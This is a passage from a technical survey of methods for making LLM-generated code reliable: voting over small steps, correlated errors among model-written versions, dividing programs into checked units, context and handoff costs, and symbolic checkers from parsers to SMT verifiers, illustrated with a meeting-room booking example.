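With p = 0.99, each additional vote in the required lead multiplies the odds that a step is correct by 99. For a million steps, k = 3 gives about a 36% chance of finishing without an error, and k = 4 gives about 99%. Since one more vote allows roughly 99 times as many steps at the same chance of success, the necessary k grows only with the logarithm of s, and the total number of model calls grows as s·ln s.

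This depends on keeping the steps small. If one call performs m steps before the vote, the expected cost is approximately

c·s·k / (p^(m−1) · (2p − 1)),

where c is the cost of one step. At p = 0.99, giving each call ten steps adds about 9% to the cost. With 100 steps per call, the cost is 2.7 times as high, and with 1,000 it is about 23,000 times as high, apart from small changes in k. It is the same exponential as in the table above, with votes in place of checks.

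Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. MAKER made every move correctly using gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and k = 3. The model's error rate was on the order of one in a thousand, so a single call per move would have produced about a thousand errors.

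The system also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens instead of trying to repair them. Long answers usually meant the model had become confused, and about 10% of them were wrong. Discarding them barely changed the average error rate because they were rare, but it removed many of the cases where a step got two wrong votes in a row. Those cases were far more common than they would have been if errors were independent. One move still took 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print for that move, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one.

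The run shows that voting can suppress errors over a very long task, but the task was unusually convenient. The prompt contained the full strategy (two rules for choosing the next move), and the division into steps was obvious. Each step had exactly one correct answer, so the system could tally votes by counting identical answers. A few lines of code can also solve the puzzle without a language model. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test execution separately from planning. In a smaller experiment, the model also chose how to divide the task, again by voting. It multiplied five-digit numbers without error and got 95% of six-digit multiplications right.

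MAKER wrote no programs in either experiment. Two correct versions of the merge unit will rarely have the same text, so voting on code requires running the versions and comparing their outputs. This works, but less well than the formula predicts.

### Correlated errors

N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, has several teams write the same program and uses the output that most versions agree on. If the versions fail independently, the majority is almost never wrong. But in a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs by 27 programmers failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

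Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with coding agents. They used the original specification, which describes a program that decides whether to launch a missile and involves a lot of geometry. They ran the 48 versions that passed a screening of 200 tests on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, whereas 115 would be expected if the versions failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

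Voting still helped a lot. On average, a single version failed on 387 inputs and a group of three failed on 131. About two thirds of all possible groups of three never failed. But if the failures had been independent, the average for a group of three would have been below one.

Contest-style problems gave a weaker result. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared programs by twelve models on 224 problems. Voting among five versions raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the versions came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the gain expected from independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between models from the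 same developer and between more accurate models, so errors may become more correlated as models improve.

Checkers' errors can be correlated too. In Aksu's formula, two independent checks with α = 0.1 are as good as one with α = 0.01. But in Iyengar's study of eight language models judging answers to mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of them. Taking the majority of nine judgments instead of a single one raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones, so the ratio that multiplies the odds fell slightly, from 1.84 to 1.79. Nine judgments did help on a set of hard science questions, where most of the judges accepted fewer of the wrong answers.

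The loop works worst when the model writes both the code and its test from the same misunderstanding. Suppose bookings that only touch should be merged, but the model treats them as separate. It will write a merge function that keeps them apart and a test that expects this. The function will pass, and so will every later version based on the same misunderstanding. For this kind of error, α is close to 1, whatever its average.

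### Units the model cannot write

A unit takes 1/p generations on average, so one that the model can't write would take an unlimited number. The average p across units doesn't show how much a single hard unit matters. Suppose 19 of the 20 units have p = 0.84 and one has p = 0.04. The average is still 0.8, but with a perfect checker the expected work is 48 generations, compared with 25 when every unit has p = 0.8, and the hard unit accounts for more than half of the 48. With α = 0.1, the program's chance of being right falls from 61% to 21%, because the checker will probably accept a wrong version of the hard unit before the model produces a right one.

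Such differences in difficulty are common. Iyengar reports that Llama 3 8B solved problems from a mathematics collection 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them. The measured success rates for each problem give only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Strong systems also leave some problems unsolved. Of 500 real bug reports in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 26 were not resolved by any of the 175 systems whose results Iyengar examined.

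For voting, the critical value is higher than zero. If the model gives the same wrong answer more than half the time, additional votes make that answer more likely to win. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) showed this with MAKER's voting rule on a different puzzle, in which two rows of checkers have to change places. The prompt again contained the strategy. GPT-5.2 with voting solved the puzzle with 16 pieces per side in 96% of runs but never solved it with 15, because the shorter puzzle contained a position where the model was wrong more than half the time. For o4-mini, voting raised success from 14% to 76% with 11 pieces per side but did not help with 13.

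To make the steps less isolated, their system asks the model to play eight moves ahead when the votes on a move disagree. It does this from the current position and from the one before it, then counts the votes for the disputed move in these longer sequences. A wrong move sometimes leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which the model can detect and correct. With this change, o4-mini solved the puzzle with 13 pieces per side in 76% of runs, and GPT-5.2 solved the one with 15 in every run. The smallest units are therefore not always the best, even though the cost formula favours them. The difficult positions also differed between models, so switching models is a sensible response when a unit keeps failing.

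### Wrong decompositions

All of these formulas assume that a program is right if each of its units is right. This assumption fails when the plan is bad. Suppose the plan for the meeting room allows the merge unit to leave touching bookings separate, and requires the free-slots unit to report the gap between each pair of neighbours. Both units can meet their contracts, and the program will still list the room as free from 11:15 to 11:15. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) includes such errors among the ways agents fail. In these cases, the agent understands the goal but divides it into steps that are wrong, incomplete or badly ordered.

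Checking each unit more strictly does not fix a bad plan. The checker in the proof by Botta and colleagues is stronger than any unit test because it accepts a partial text only if it can be continued into a correct whole. It would therefore reject a bad plan at the first unit that rules out a correct program. No such checker exists for ordinary software, so a check of the complete program is still necessary.

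A bad plan wastes less work when each unit takes little work to get right. If a plan is right with probability d and the final check is perfect, the expected number of generations is n/(p·d). With p = 0.8, n = 20 and d = 0.5, that is 50 generations, still far below 1,735. But if the final check misses a fault in the plan, the program's chance of being right can't be much higher than d.

Some faults in a plan show up before the program is finished, when the model tries to write a unit that depends on an earlier one. A loop that only moves forward can't go back to fix them. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, analysed an extreme case, a checker whose score always arrives one step late. The score can't help choose the current step, but it shows whether the previous choice was good. Their algorithm sometimes erases the last step and tries again, with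 a probability that depends on the scores. They prove that, for a broad class of checker errors, this keeps the errors from building up as the text gets longer. In a program, the equivalent is to reopen a unit that has already passed its check, or its contract, when the next unit turns out to be impossible to write.

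## Choosing the units and deciding what the model sees for each

A person or a model has to choose the units before a loop can check them. The choice determines how hard each unit is to write, whether a tool can test it separately, and how much of the rest of the program the model needs in its context.

### What makes a good unit

A good unit has a narrow interface, meaning few values pass in and out. A tool can check the unit against its specification without the rest of the program, and the model can write it knowing little beyond that specification.

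The merge unit of the meeting-room program meets all of these conditions, because it takes one list and returns one list. Splitting it into a unit that finds every pair of bookings that overlap or touch and a unit that combines them would make the program harder to write. The combining unit would receive a list of pairs and have to link them into chains. For example, 09:00-10:30 overlaps 10:00-11:15, which touches 11:15-12:00, so all three belong together even though the first and last neither overlap nor touch. A single pass through the sorted list handles such chains with no extra work.

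The contracts for merging and for finding free slots can share two definitions:

```
covered(pairs)  = all minutes t with s <= t < e for some (s, e) in pairs
separate(pairs) = every (s, e) has s < e, and every pair ends
                  strictly before the next one starts

merge(bookings) -> result
  requires  every (s, e) in bookings has s < e
            bookings are in order of start time
  ensures   separate(result)
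            covered(result) = covered(bookings)

free_slots(merged, opens, closes) -> result
  requires  separate(merged)
            opens < closes
  ensures   separate(result)
            covered(result) = {opens, ..., closes - 1} minus covered(merged)
```

A booking includes its start minute but not its end minute, so 11:15-12:00 covers minutes 675 to 719. The word "strictly" rules out pairs that touch, so it replaces the earlier phrase "the fewest pairs". For any valid input, exactly one output meets each contract. A day has only 1,440 minutes, so a test can compute both sets and compare them. It can also check the merge unit before the free-slots unit exists.

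The contracts also define the result in cases that a description in ordinary language would probably leave out. If a booking runs from 07:00 to 08:20 and the room opens at 08:00, the first free slot starts at 08:20. If the bookings fill the whole day, the result is an empty list.

The prompt for `free_slots` needs to include the fact that its input satisfies `separate`, but it can leave out the loop that merges the bookings. The context for a unit can therefore include the previous unit's contract instead of its code. Proving that the contracts fit together is a separate task, which comes up again when the units are joined.

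### Parsel: sampling the parts and recombining them

Zelikman, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Parsel*, built an early version of this method. A Parsel program is an indented outline. Each line describes a function in ordinary language, gives a constraint such as an input with its expected output, or refers to a function described elsewhere. For competition problems, the system worked in four steps:

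1. GPT-3 read the problem and wrote a plan in ordinary language.
2. Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, translated the plan into a Parsel outline.
3. Codex wrote several implementations of each function. Its prompt contained the names, arguments and descriptions of the functions to be called, but not their code.
4. An ordinary program, the synthesizer, combined the implementations and ran the combinations until one satisfied the constraints.

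Because the prompts left out the code of other functions, the synthesizer could swap one implementation of a helper function for another without changing the functions that call it.

The last step depends on which functions have tests. If all of them do, and no functions call each other in a circle, the synthesizer starts with the functions that call no others. It keeps an implementation that passes and moves up to the callers, as in the loop described earlier but with resampling instead of repair. The synthesizer can check a function without tests only through a function that calls it, so it has to try implementations of the two together. If k functions depend on each other in this way and each has n implementations, there are n^k combinations.

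Running a combination takes very little compute compared with generating code. Sixteen implementations of each of five functions take about as much generation as 16 complete programs, but they can be combined into 16^5, or about a million, different programs. Suppose each implementation is right half the time, independently of the others. Then the chance that at least one of 16 complete programs is correct is 1 − (1 − 0.5^5)^16, or about 40%. The chance that the separate implementations include a correct one for every function is more than 99.9%. The tests still have to pick out a correct combination from about a million candidates, and a weak test suite will pass many wrong ones.

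On the hardest problems in APPS, a collection of programming problems, Parsel raised the share solved from 14.5% to 25.5%. Few functions had their own tests in this experiment, so the gain probably came more from recombining parts than from checking each one before the functions that call it. Zelikman and colleagues also had Codex write 16 Python programs directly from each of the same plans. These programs solved only 6% of a sample of 100 problems, all of which Parsel had solved too, so the plans alone don't explain Parsel's result.

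Parsel raised the share of HumanEval problems that GPT-4 solved from 67% to 85%. Most of the gain came from tests that the model had written, because GPT-4 without Parsel reached 81% when it used the same tests to choose among 32 samples. Parsel's advantage over GPT-4 alone was larger when a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. By that measure, Parsel solved 91.5% with up to eight outlines and eight implementations per function, compared with 82.3% for GPT-4 alone with 64 complete programs. The problems that GPT-4 could solve only with Parsel needed 4.2 functions on average, and the others needed 2.8.

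Planning was a weak point for GPT-3, and its outlines led to solutions for only two of ten problems. One of the researchers, an experienced competitive programmer, wrote outlines by hand for the same ten and solved five in six hours. The programmer also found that adding a test often did more to produce a working function than rewording its description.

### Dividing while writing

Parsel needs a complete outline before any code exists. FunCoder, the system in *Divide-and-Conquer Meets Consensus* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024), divides the task while the model writes the code. The model writes a function that may call helper functions that don't exist yet, giving only a header and a description for each. It then writes each helper in the same way until the remaining functions are simple. Afterwards, the system works back up from the helpers to their callers, showing the model the finished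 helpers and having it rewrite each caller.

Without tests, FunCoder chooses among versions of a function by running them on the same inputs. It keeps the version whose outputs agree most often with those of the others, so this is a form of voting on behaviour. An experiment with GPT-3.5 on HumanEval added the parts one by one:

| Method | Problems solved | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 68.3% | 887 |
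| Division into helper functions | 72.6% | 1,234 |
| Division, then rewriting callers once the helpers are finished | 78.7% | 3,343 |
| The same, with a choice among 11 versions by agreement | 85.4% | 5,402 |

Division alone gained 4.3 percentage points, or about seven problems out of 164. Rewriting the callers gained more, presumably because a model uses a helper more accurately when it can see the finished code. The final step added the most, but sampling without division has a similar effect. CodeT, which samples 11 complete solutions and uses generated tests to choose one, scored 81.1%, a gain about three quarters as large as FunCoder's total gain.

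Dividing problems into parts helped more on harder problems. On a set of competition problems, GPT-3.5 solved 20.2% directly, 23.2% with sampling (CodeT) and 31.4% with division (FunCoder). Neither method helped much on the hardest group, where each raised GPT-4's score from 1.7% to 3.4%.

### Whole classes or single methods

Classes are a better test of dividing code into units than the functions in HumanEval, which are no longer hard for models and are too short to need much division. A class groups several functions, called methods, that share stored data and often call each other. Researchers have used ClassEval, a benchmark of 100 Python classes with 412 methods, to compare three ways of writing a class. The model can write the whole class at once, write one method at a time with the earlier ones in view, or write each method separately without seeing the code of the others.

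In the original 2023 experiments, only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did best when writing the whole class at once. The weaker models did better writing one method at a time. *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with eight newer models after repairing faulty descriptions and tests in the benchmark. On average, 47% of classes were fully correct when the model wrote them whole, 42% when it wrote one method at a time with the earlier ones in view, and 35% when it wrote the methods separately. Splitting the class into methods without using tests beat whole-class generation for only two of the eight models, by 2 and 6 percentage points. With 100 classes and one attempt at each, differences of that size could be due to chance.

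The repairs also cut the gap between writing the whole class at once and writing one method at a time with the earlier ones in view, from 9.8 points to 4.9. When a description is wrong or vague, the model may misread it in an early method and then build later methods on the misreading. Step-by-step generation therefore depends more on good specifications than whole-class generation does.

Liang and colleagues then added tests. The model first worked out which methods call which others, so that it could write the called methods before their callers. It wrote each method with that method's tests in the prompt, ran the tests, and had up to three attempts at repair. The share of classes that were correct on hidden tests rose by 12 to 26 percentage points over each model's best result without tests, to as much as 71%.

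Little of this gain can have come from repair. The largest improvement, from 45% to 71%, was for gpt-oss-120B, which needed to repair only 15 of the 412 methods. Nearly all the others passed their tests on the first attempt, so the tests probably helped mainly by showing the model what the method had to do. This agrees with the Parsel programmer's experience that a test can be the clearest description. Liang and colleagues did not give the same tests to a model writing the whole class at once, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from dividing the class into methods.

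The strongest models got about 91% of methods right but only about 70% of classes. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to methods that work individually but not together. The average class has 4.12 methods, though, so independent errors in the methods would alone reduce the success rate for classes to about 68% (0.91^4.12). Dependencies do seem to make the work harder, since the strong models' success rates were 8 to 16 points lower on classes whose methods call each other.

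The models put the methods in a valid order for 89 to 97 of the 100 classes. When they made mistakes, it was often because they ordered the methods by name, for example putting "add" before "restock" when the calls in the code required the opposite.

*ClassEval-Pro* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of writing larger classes, averaging about 118 lines, with models that included GPT-5.1. The best model got 45.6% of the classes right in one attempt. Writing the methods in dependency order, starting with those that rely on no others, helped weaker models by up to 9.4 points. When models wrote every part without seeing the others, success fell as low as 1.3%. The researchers examined 500 failures by hand and found that 38% involved dependencies.

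These results set a minimum for what the model should see. A method that adds a booking and a method that cancels one both depend on how the class stores bookings. If the description doesn't specify this, two separate model calls may produce methods that rely on different ways of storing them, and both methods can look sensible until they run together.

### Division after a failure

A system can also try the whole task in one pass first and divide it only if that fails. Khan, Gulwani and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLM-Guided Compositional Program Synthesis* for text transformations defined by a few examples, such as extracting the street and postcode from a full address. They first removed every task that GPT-4o could solve in a single call or in up to four further attempts at fixing its own program (self-reflection), which left 665 tasks.

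For each of these, the system kept a part of the failed program and had the model write the rest. It did this in one of three ways:

- It kept the first operation, such as splitting the address at the commas. It ran this operation on the example inputs and used the results as the inputs of a new, smaller task.
- It kept the last operation, such as joining two pieces of text. The model proposed values for the pieces, and the system ran the operation to check that they gave the desired output. Finding each piece was then a new task.
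- It kept the whole failed program and had the model write a second program to turn its wrong outputs into the right ones.

Together, these solved 210 of the 665 tasks, or 31.6%, with fewer than six model calls per task. When the model had to write Excel formulas instead of Python, the share was 19.7% of 1,134 tasks. Running the retained code produces exact examples for the new unit, so nobody has to write its specification.

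The experiment doesn't show that division was necessary, because Khan and colleagues did not give the model the same number of extra attempts without division, which might have solved some of the 210 tasks. The tasks also overlap, because the researchers created them by splitting the examples of 327 transformations in 18 different ways. Keeping the whole failed program was the most successful of the three strategies, solving 115 tasks, and it resembles repair more than division.

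### Modular code does not help by itself

If separate functions make programs easier to write, examples of modular code might make a model more accurate. In an earlier study, Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite example programs into smaller functions, and reported that models given the rewritten examples solved more problems.

Kang, Seo and Kim (2024), in *Revisiting the Impact of Pursuing Modularity for Code Generation*, suspected that the rewriting had changed more than the structure. They scored modularity by comparing the number of functions in a program with the number its complexity called for. They put two example solutions in the prompt and varied the style of those examples. Human programmers also took the programs that GPT-3.5 had made modular and moved each function's body back to where the program called it. This gave pairs of examples that differed only in modularity.

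On competition problems from CodeContests, only one of five models, DeepSeekCoder 33B, did better with the modular version of these pairs, solving 9.4% of problems compared with 8.8% with the non-modular version. Code Llama 34B solved 3.4% with modular examples and 5.6% with non-modular ones. When the examples were solutions that people had originally written, all five models did worse with the modular ones. Two models that Kang and colleagues trained further on modular solutions also did worse than the same models trained on non-modular ones.

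The suspicion about rewriting was probably right. On APPS, DeepSeekCoder 6.7B improved from 10.7% to 13.5% with examples rewritten by GPT-3.5, and it still reached 12.6% after the programmers removed the functions from those examples. About two thirds of the gain therefore didn't depend on modularity. Kang and colleagues also found that the models predicted modular and non-modular programs about equally well, and they suggest this is because the training data contained plenty of both.

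This is a fair objection to the idea that smaller functions are inherently easier for a language model. It does not apply to checked units, because the models in these experiments wrote the whole program in one pass, and no tool tested a function before the model wrote the next. The result is consistent with Parsel and FunCoder, where most of the benefit came from resampling, testing or recombining the functions. Dividing a program makes those steps possible but has little effect without them.

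### The cost of a long context and the cost of a handoff

When a model writes units one by one, the system's designer must also decide what to carry forward. Using one conversation for the whole task preserves everything, but the context grows, and the extra text may make the model less accurate. Starting each unit in a fresh context reduces irrelevant text, but the model then depends on a summary or an interface that may omit necessary details.

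*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) combines both effects in one formula. It defines the loss of a step as g = −ln(p), where p is the probability that the step succeeds. Because the probabilities of the steps multiply, their losses add, and a task with total loss G succeeds with probability e^(−G). The loss of a step depends on c, the number of tokens in the context, and each handoff adds a loss h.

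Their example is an agent that reconciles one ledger transaction per step. They chose the numbers to be plausible and did not measure them. The task statement has 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a handoff note has 300. Each step has a loss of g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005c, and each handoff has a loss of h = 0.02, which lowers the chance of success by about 2%.

A single agent has 1,000 + 400t tokens in its context at step t, so its loss at that step is 0.007 + 0.002t. The losses over 100 steps add up to 0.7 + 10.1 = 10.8, so the agent succeeds about 2 times in 100,000.

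Now suppose a fresh agent handles each transaction. The first transaction has a loss of 0.009. Each of the other 99 has 1,700 tokens in its context, which gives a loss of 0.0105, and the handoff adds another 0.02. The total loss is 3.03, which gives a success rate of about 5%. Handoffs account for nearly two thirds of the total.

With five transactions per agent, the first agent has a loss of 0.065, and each of the other 19 has 0.0725 plus 0.02. The total falls to 1.82, and the task succeeds about 16% of the time. The same calculation for longer runs gives:

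| Steps per agent | Handoffs | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 19 | 16% |
| 10 | 9 | 12% |
| 20 | 4 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.002% |

The best number of steps per agent, m, balances the two costs. If λ is the loss that each additional token causes and k is the number of tokens that each step adds, longer runs raise the average loss per step by about λkm/2, while the handoffs cost h/m per step. The sum is smallest at

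m = √(2h / (λk)),

which is 4.5 for these numbers. A step can be larger than one function call or smaller than one unit, so this formula does not set the size of a function. It helps determine how many units a model should write before it starts again with a fresh context.

With these numbers, one agent does better than a chain of single-step agents unless the task has at least 22 steps. Even an ideal division can't make up for poor handoffs. If every step were perfect, 99 handoffs that each had a 2% chance of failing (h = 0.02) would limit success to 14%. MAKER could make a million handoffs because each one passed on the positions of all the disks.

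A contract can do the same for code. The model can be shown the contract instead of the code if the contract states everything that the next unit depends on. But if the merge contract didn't specify whether touching bookings stay separate, a model that saw only the contract would have to guess something it could have learned from the code.

### The ledger experiment

Anchan and Sen also tested the model on real ledgers, using gpt-oss-20b with little written reasoning. Each transaction changed a running balance. Some transactions reversed an earlier one or released an amount put on hold up to twelve steps before. These identified the earlier entry only by a number, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or in the handoff note.

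First they measured how often a single agent made mistakes as its context grew. It got 2.7% of steps wrong with fewer than 2,000 tokens in the context and 71% with more than 36,000. To measure the loss from a handoff, they ran twelve transactions and then had the model do the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once from a note. The model made fewer mistakes when it started from the note. After correcting for the shorter context, they estimated a handoff loss of 0.036 for notes of about 180 tokens.

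From these measurements, they calculated that agents with five transactions each should overtake a single agent at a depth of 10 transactions. They compared the two systems on 100 ledgers at each of three greater depths:

| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Five-step agents, predicted | Five-step agents, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
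| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

These figures exclude percentage fees because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong. The five-step agents also scored higher at every depth when judged by the final balance alone, with 64% against 49%, 18% against 4%, and 10% against 0%.

The formula predicted the winner and came within 9 percentage points of every success rate, which is encouraging for such a simple formula. But the crossover remains untested, because Anchan and Sen ran no ledgers with fewer than 20 transactions. Their estimate of the crossover is also imprecise, ranging from 6 to 27 transactions. They settled the details of the analysis after all the runs were complete, so this was not strictly a prediction. The experiment also covers only one small model on one task that isn't programming. A model whose accuracy holds up better in a long context would have a later crossover, or none.

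A smaller experiment with the same model shows that the effect of context depends on what counts as a mistake. Given arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text, the model got the arithmetic wrong about 6% of the time, the same as without that text. But the instructions at the top also required an answer line, and the model left it out in 25.5% of the longest prompts and in none of the shortest. In most of these cases the number was right. This suggests repeating a coding rule such as "times are minutes after midnight" next to the request for each unit, because the model may be able to write the function and still overlook a convention from the start of a long conversation.

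### One agent or several

Some researchers argue that dividing a task among agents can't help. According to Anchan and Sen, Tran and Kiela prove that a single agent with the same reasoning budget does at least as well as any system whose agents pass summaries. Their proof uses the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that a summary computed from a text can't contain more information about the answer than the text does. Ao and colleagues similarly prove that, unless the agents receive new information from outside, an ideal central decision maker with access to everything they know will decide at least as well as the whole network.

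In experiments with three families of models, Tran and Kiela found that single agents had an advantage over multiple agents on questions that require combining several facts. Kim and colleagues found that additional agents helped on some kinds of task but lowered performance by up to 70% on sequential planning, where each step depends on the earlier ones, as is often the case in programming.

The proofs are correct, but they assume that the single agent makes perfect use of its context, which in Anchan and Sen's terms means that g(c) is the same for every c. A single agent then has a loss of L·g over L steps, and a divided system has the same loss plus h for each handoff, so division can never reduce the loss. If g rises with c, a fresh context avoids some loss at every step, and division gives a lower total loss on long enough tasks, provided that the loss avoided over an agent's whole run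 exceeds the loss added by one handoff. The two camps therefore disagree about whether accuracy per step falls as the context fills up. The answer depends on the model and task, and a developer can measure it. Tran and Kiela's own results are consistent with this, because divided systems did better than the single agent when its context was corrupted heavily enough.

This dispute is about contexts and largely doesn't affect the case for checking units. A test result is new information from outside, so Ao and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to a system that runs tests between its agents. But a single agent can run the same tests, writing and checking one unit after another in the same conversation. It can also clear its own context between units and continue from a summary, which has the same benefits and drawbacks as a handoff to another agent.

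How a system divides the task can matter more than the number of agents. Anchan and Sen cite an experiment by Jwalapuram and colleagues on calculations for several investors whose transactions were scattered through long price tables. As a single agent, GPT-5 scored 57.0 by answering several times and taking the most common answer. Frameworks that automatically organised a group of agents added at most 6.6 points and cost two to five times as much. An expert designed a division that gave each investor separate agents for extracting and calculating the figures, with ordinary code controlling the order. This raised the score to 96.5 and cost about 16% more than the single-agent method. The same design barely helped the weaker GPT-4o, which went from 22.1 to 22.6, perhaps because it couldn't do the individual steps reliably even in a short context.

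## Symbolic checkers and what each can catch

A checker's false acceptance rate is an average over many kinds of error. Most checkers catch some kinds every time and miss others every time. The faulty merge unit described earlier, which ends a merged booking when the second booking ends, shows how they differ:

```
def merge(bookings: list[tuple[int, int]]) -> list[tuple[int, int]]:
    result = []
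    for s, e in bookings:
        if result and s <= result[-1][1]:
            result[-1] = (result[-1][0], e)    # should use the larger end time
        else:
            result.append((s, e))
    return result
```

For the bookings (1, 10) and (2, 3), it returns (1, 3) instead of (1, 10). Half of the unit's contract doesn't expose the mistake, because a single pair always satisfies `separate(result)`. The other half does:

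```
covered(result) = covered(bookings)
```

The bookings cover minutes 1 to 9, and the result covers only minutes 1 and 2.

| Checker | What it needs besides the code | What it reports | Merge bug | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | Nothing | Places where the text breaks the grammar | Passes | Milliseconds |
| Linter | A list of suspicious patterns | Warnings with line numbers | Passes | Seconds at most |
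| Type checker | Type annotations | Values of the wrong type | Passes | Usually seconds |
| Unit tests | Inputs with expected outputs | Failed cases | Rejects only if a test has one booking inside another | Writing the tests |
| Property-based tests | A property and a generator of random inputs | An input that breaks the property | Almost certainly rejects | Many runs of the code |
| Static analyser | Rules about unsafe operations | Possible faults, including false alarms | Passes | Sorting the warnings |
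| Bounded model checker | A property and a size limit | A failing input, or none up to the limit | Rejects | Solver time, which can rise steeply with the limit |
| SMT-based verifier | A contract and loop invariants | Statements it proved, refuted or gave up on | Rejects | Writing invariants and hints |
| Proof assistant | A contract and a proof | Goals that still need a proof | Accepts no proof | Writing the proof |

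The checkers are ordered only roughly by strength. A static analyser covers every possible run of the program but checks for only a few kinds of fault, while a test can expose any kind of fault but only on one input.

### Parsers, linters and type checkers

A parser turns program text into a tree of statements and expressions. A linter looks for patterns that usually indicate a mistake, such as an unused variable. A type checker works out what kind of value each expression produces and compares it with what the surrounding code requires. The later end time and the larger end time are both integers, so all three tools accept the faulty merge function.

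Type checkers catch many errors with little computation. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) examined programs written by six open models in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. About 94% of the compile errors were type errors, and 6% were syntax errors.

A type checker catches more errors when the program uses more specific types. For example, if the parse unit returns a start and a duration instead of a start and an end, the checker misses the error when all these values are plain integers. If the program defines separate types for times and durations, the checker reports the mismatch where the result is passed to the merge unit.

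### Tests and random inputs

A unit test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. The faulty function passes a test with the original four bookings but fails one with (1, 10) and (2, 3). The tests catch the fault only if the person or model writing them thinks of that case.

In property-based testing, the developer states a property that every output must have, and a tool checks it on randomly generated inputs. Here the property is the postcondition about covered minutes, so nobody has to work out expected outputs. If the tool draws two bookings by choosing all four times at random, one booking lies inside the other about a third of the time, which triggers the bug. The chance that 20 pairs all miss it is (2/3)^20, or about 0.03%.

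The generator matters as much as the property. If it produces only one-hour bookings, no booking can lie strictly inside another, so the tool will never find the bug. Random generation can also miss rare cases. Only about one random booking in 720 ends exactly at midnight, so 100 random bookings would miss a fault at midnight 87% of the time. Good generators therefore deliberately include extreme values.

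### Static analysis and bounded model checking

A static analyser examines code without running it. It might show that the merge function never reads the last element of an empty list, because the function checks for an empty list first. But it would miss the wrong end time, which breaks no general rule about safe code. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that these tools also produce a large number of warnings, many of them false alarms.

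General rules also miss violations of a project's own conventions. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 defects in changes to ten open-source projects. One defect was a database module that imported code from the web interface. Nine free tools, including linters, compilers and static analysers, together found 8 of the 31.

A bounded model checker looks for a failure among all inputs up to a size limit. It typically translates the program and the property into one large formula and has a solver search for an input that breaks the property. With a limit of three bookings, the tool can replace the loop with three copies of its body. The solver reasons symbolically about the possible lists of three bookings in a day, of which there are about 10^18, instead of running each one. Any limit of two or more bookings exposes the merge bug, but a limit of three would miss a fault that needs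 four bookings.

### How an SMT-based verifier works

Dafny, a programming language with built-in contracts, and Verus, a verifier for Rust, can prove that code meets its contract on inputs of every size. They translate the code and the contract into logical formulas and pass these to an SMT solver.

Loops make this difficult. The merge loop runs once per booking, and since the number of bookings has no limit, the verifier can't write out every iteration. The programmer or the model therefore has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first iteration and remains true after each one. After the loop has processed i bookings, this invariant should hold:

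```
invariant  separate(result)
           covered(result) = covered(first i bookings)
           the last pair in result starts no later than
               any booking still to come
```

Shah, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Sundance*, set out the three statements, called proof obligations or verification conditions, that Verus has to prove about a loop:

1. The invariant holds when the loop starts.
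2. If it holds before an iteration, it holds after that iteration.
3. If it holds when the loop ends, the postcondition holds.

Two of these are easy for the merge unit. At the start, the result is empty and no bookings have been processed, so neither covers any minutes. At the end, "first i bookings" means all of them, so the first two lines of the invariant become the postcondition.

The bug appears in the second obligation. To prove a statement, the verifier asks the solver for a case where the assumptions are true and the statement is false. Suppose the last pair in the result is (a, b) and the next booking, (s, e), overlaps or touches it. The faulty code replaces (a, b) with (a, e) and leaves the other pairs alone. The solver therefore looks for numbers such that

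```
a <= s <= b   and   s < e
and exactly one of these is true:
    a <= t < b  or  s <= t < e      (minute t was booked)
    a <= t < e                      (the new pair covers minute t)
```

The checker can choose a = 1, b = 10, s = 2, e = 3 and t = 5. The first booking covers minute 5 and the new pair doesn't, so the proof fails and these values are a counterexample.

When the larger end time replaces e, no such numbers exist. Any minute in the new pair comes either before b, so it belongs to the old pair, or between b and e, so it belongs to the new booking. The solver finds the formula unsatisfiable, which proves the step for lists of any length.

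The condition a ≤ s comes from the third line of the invariant. Without that line, the solver could choose a = 5, b = 10, s = 2 and e = 3, and even the correct code would then lose minute 2. A sorted list never produces these values, but the solver can use only what the invariant states about earlier iterations. A verifier can therefore reject correct code because its invariant is too weak.

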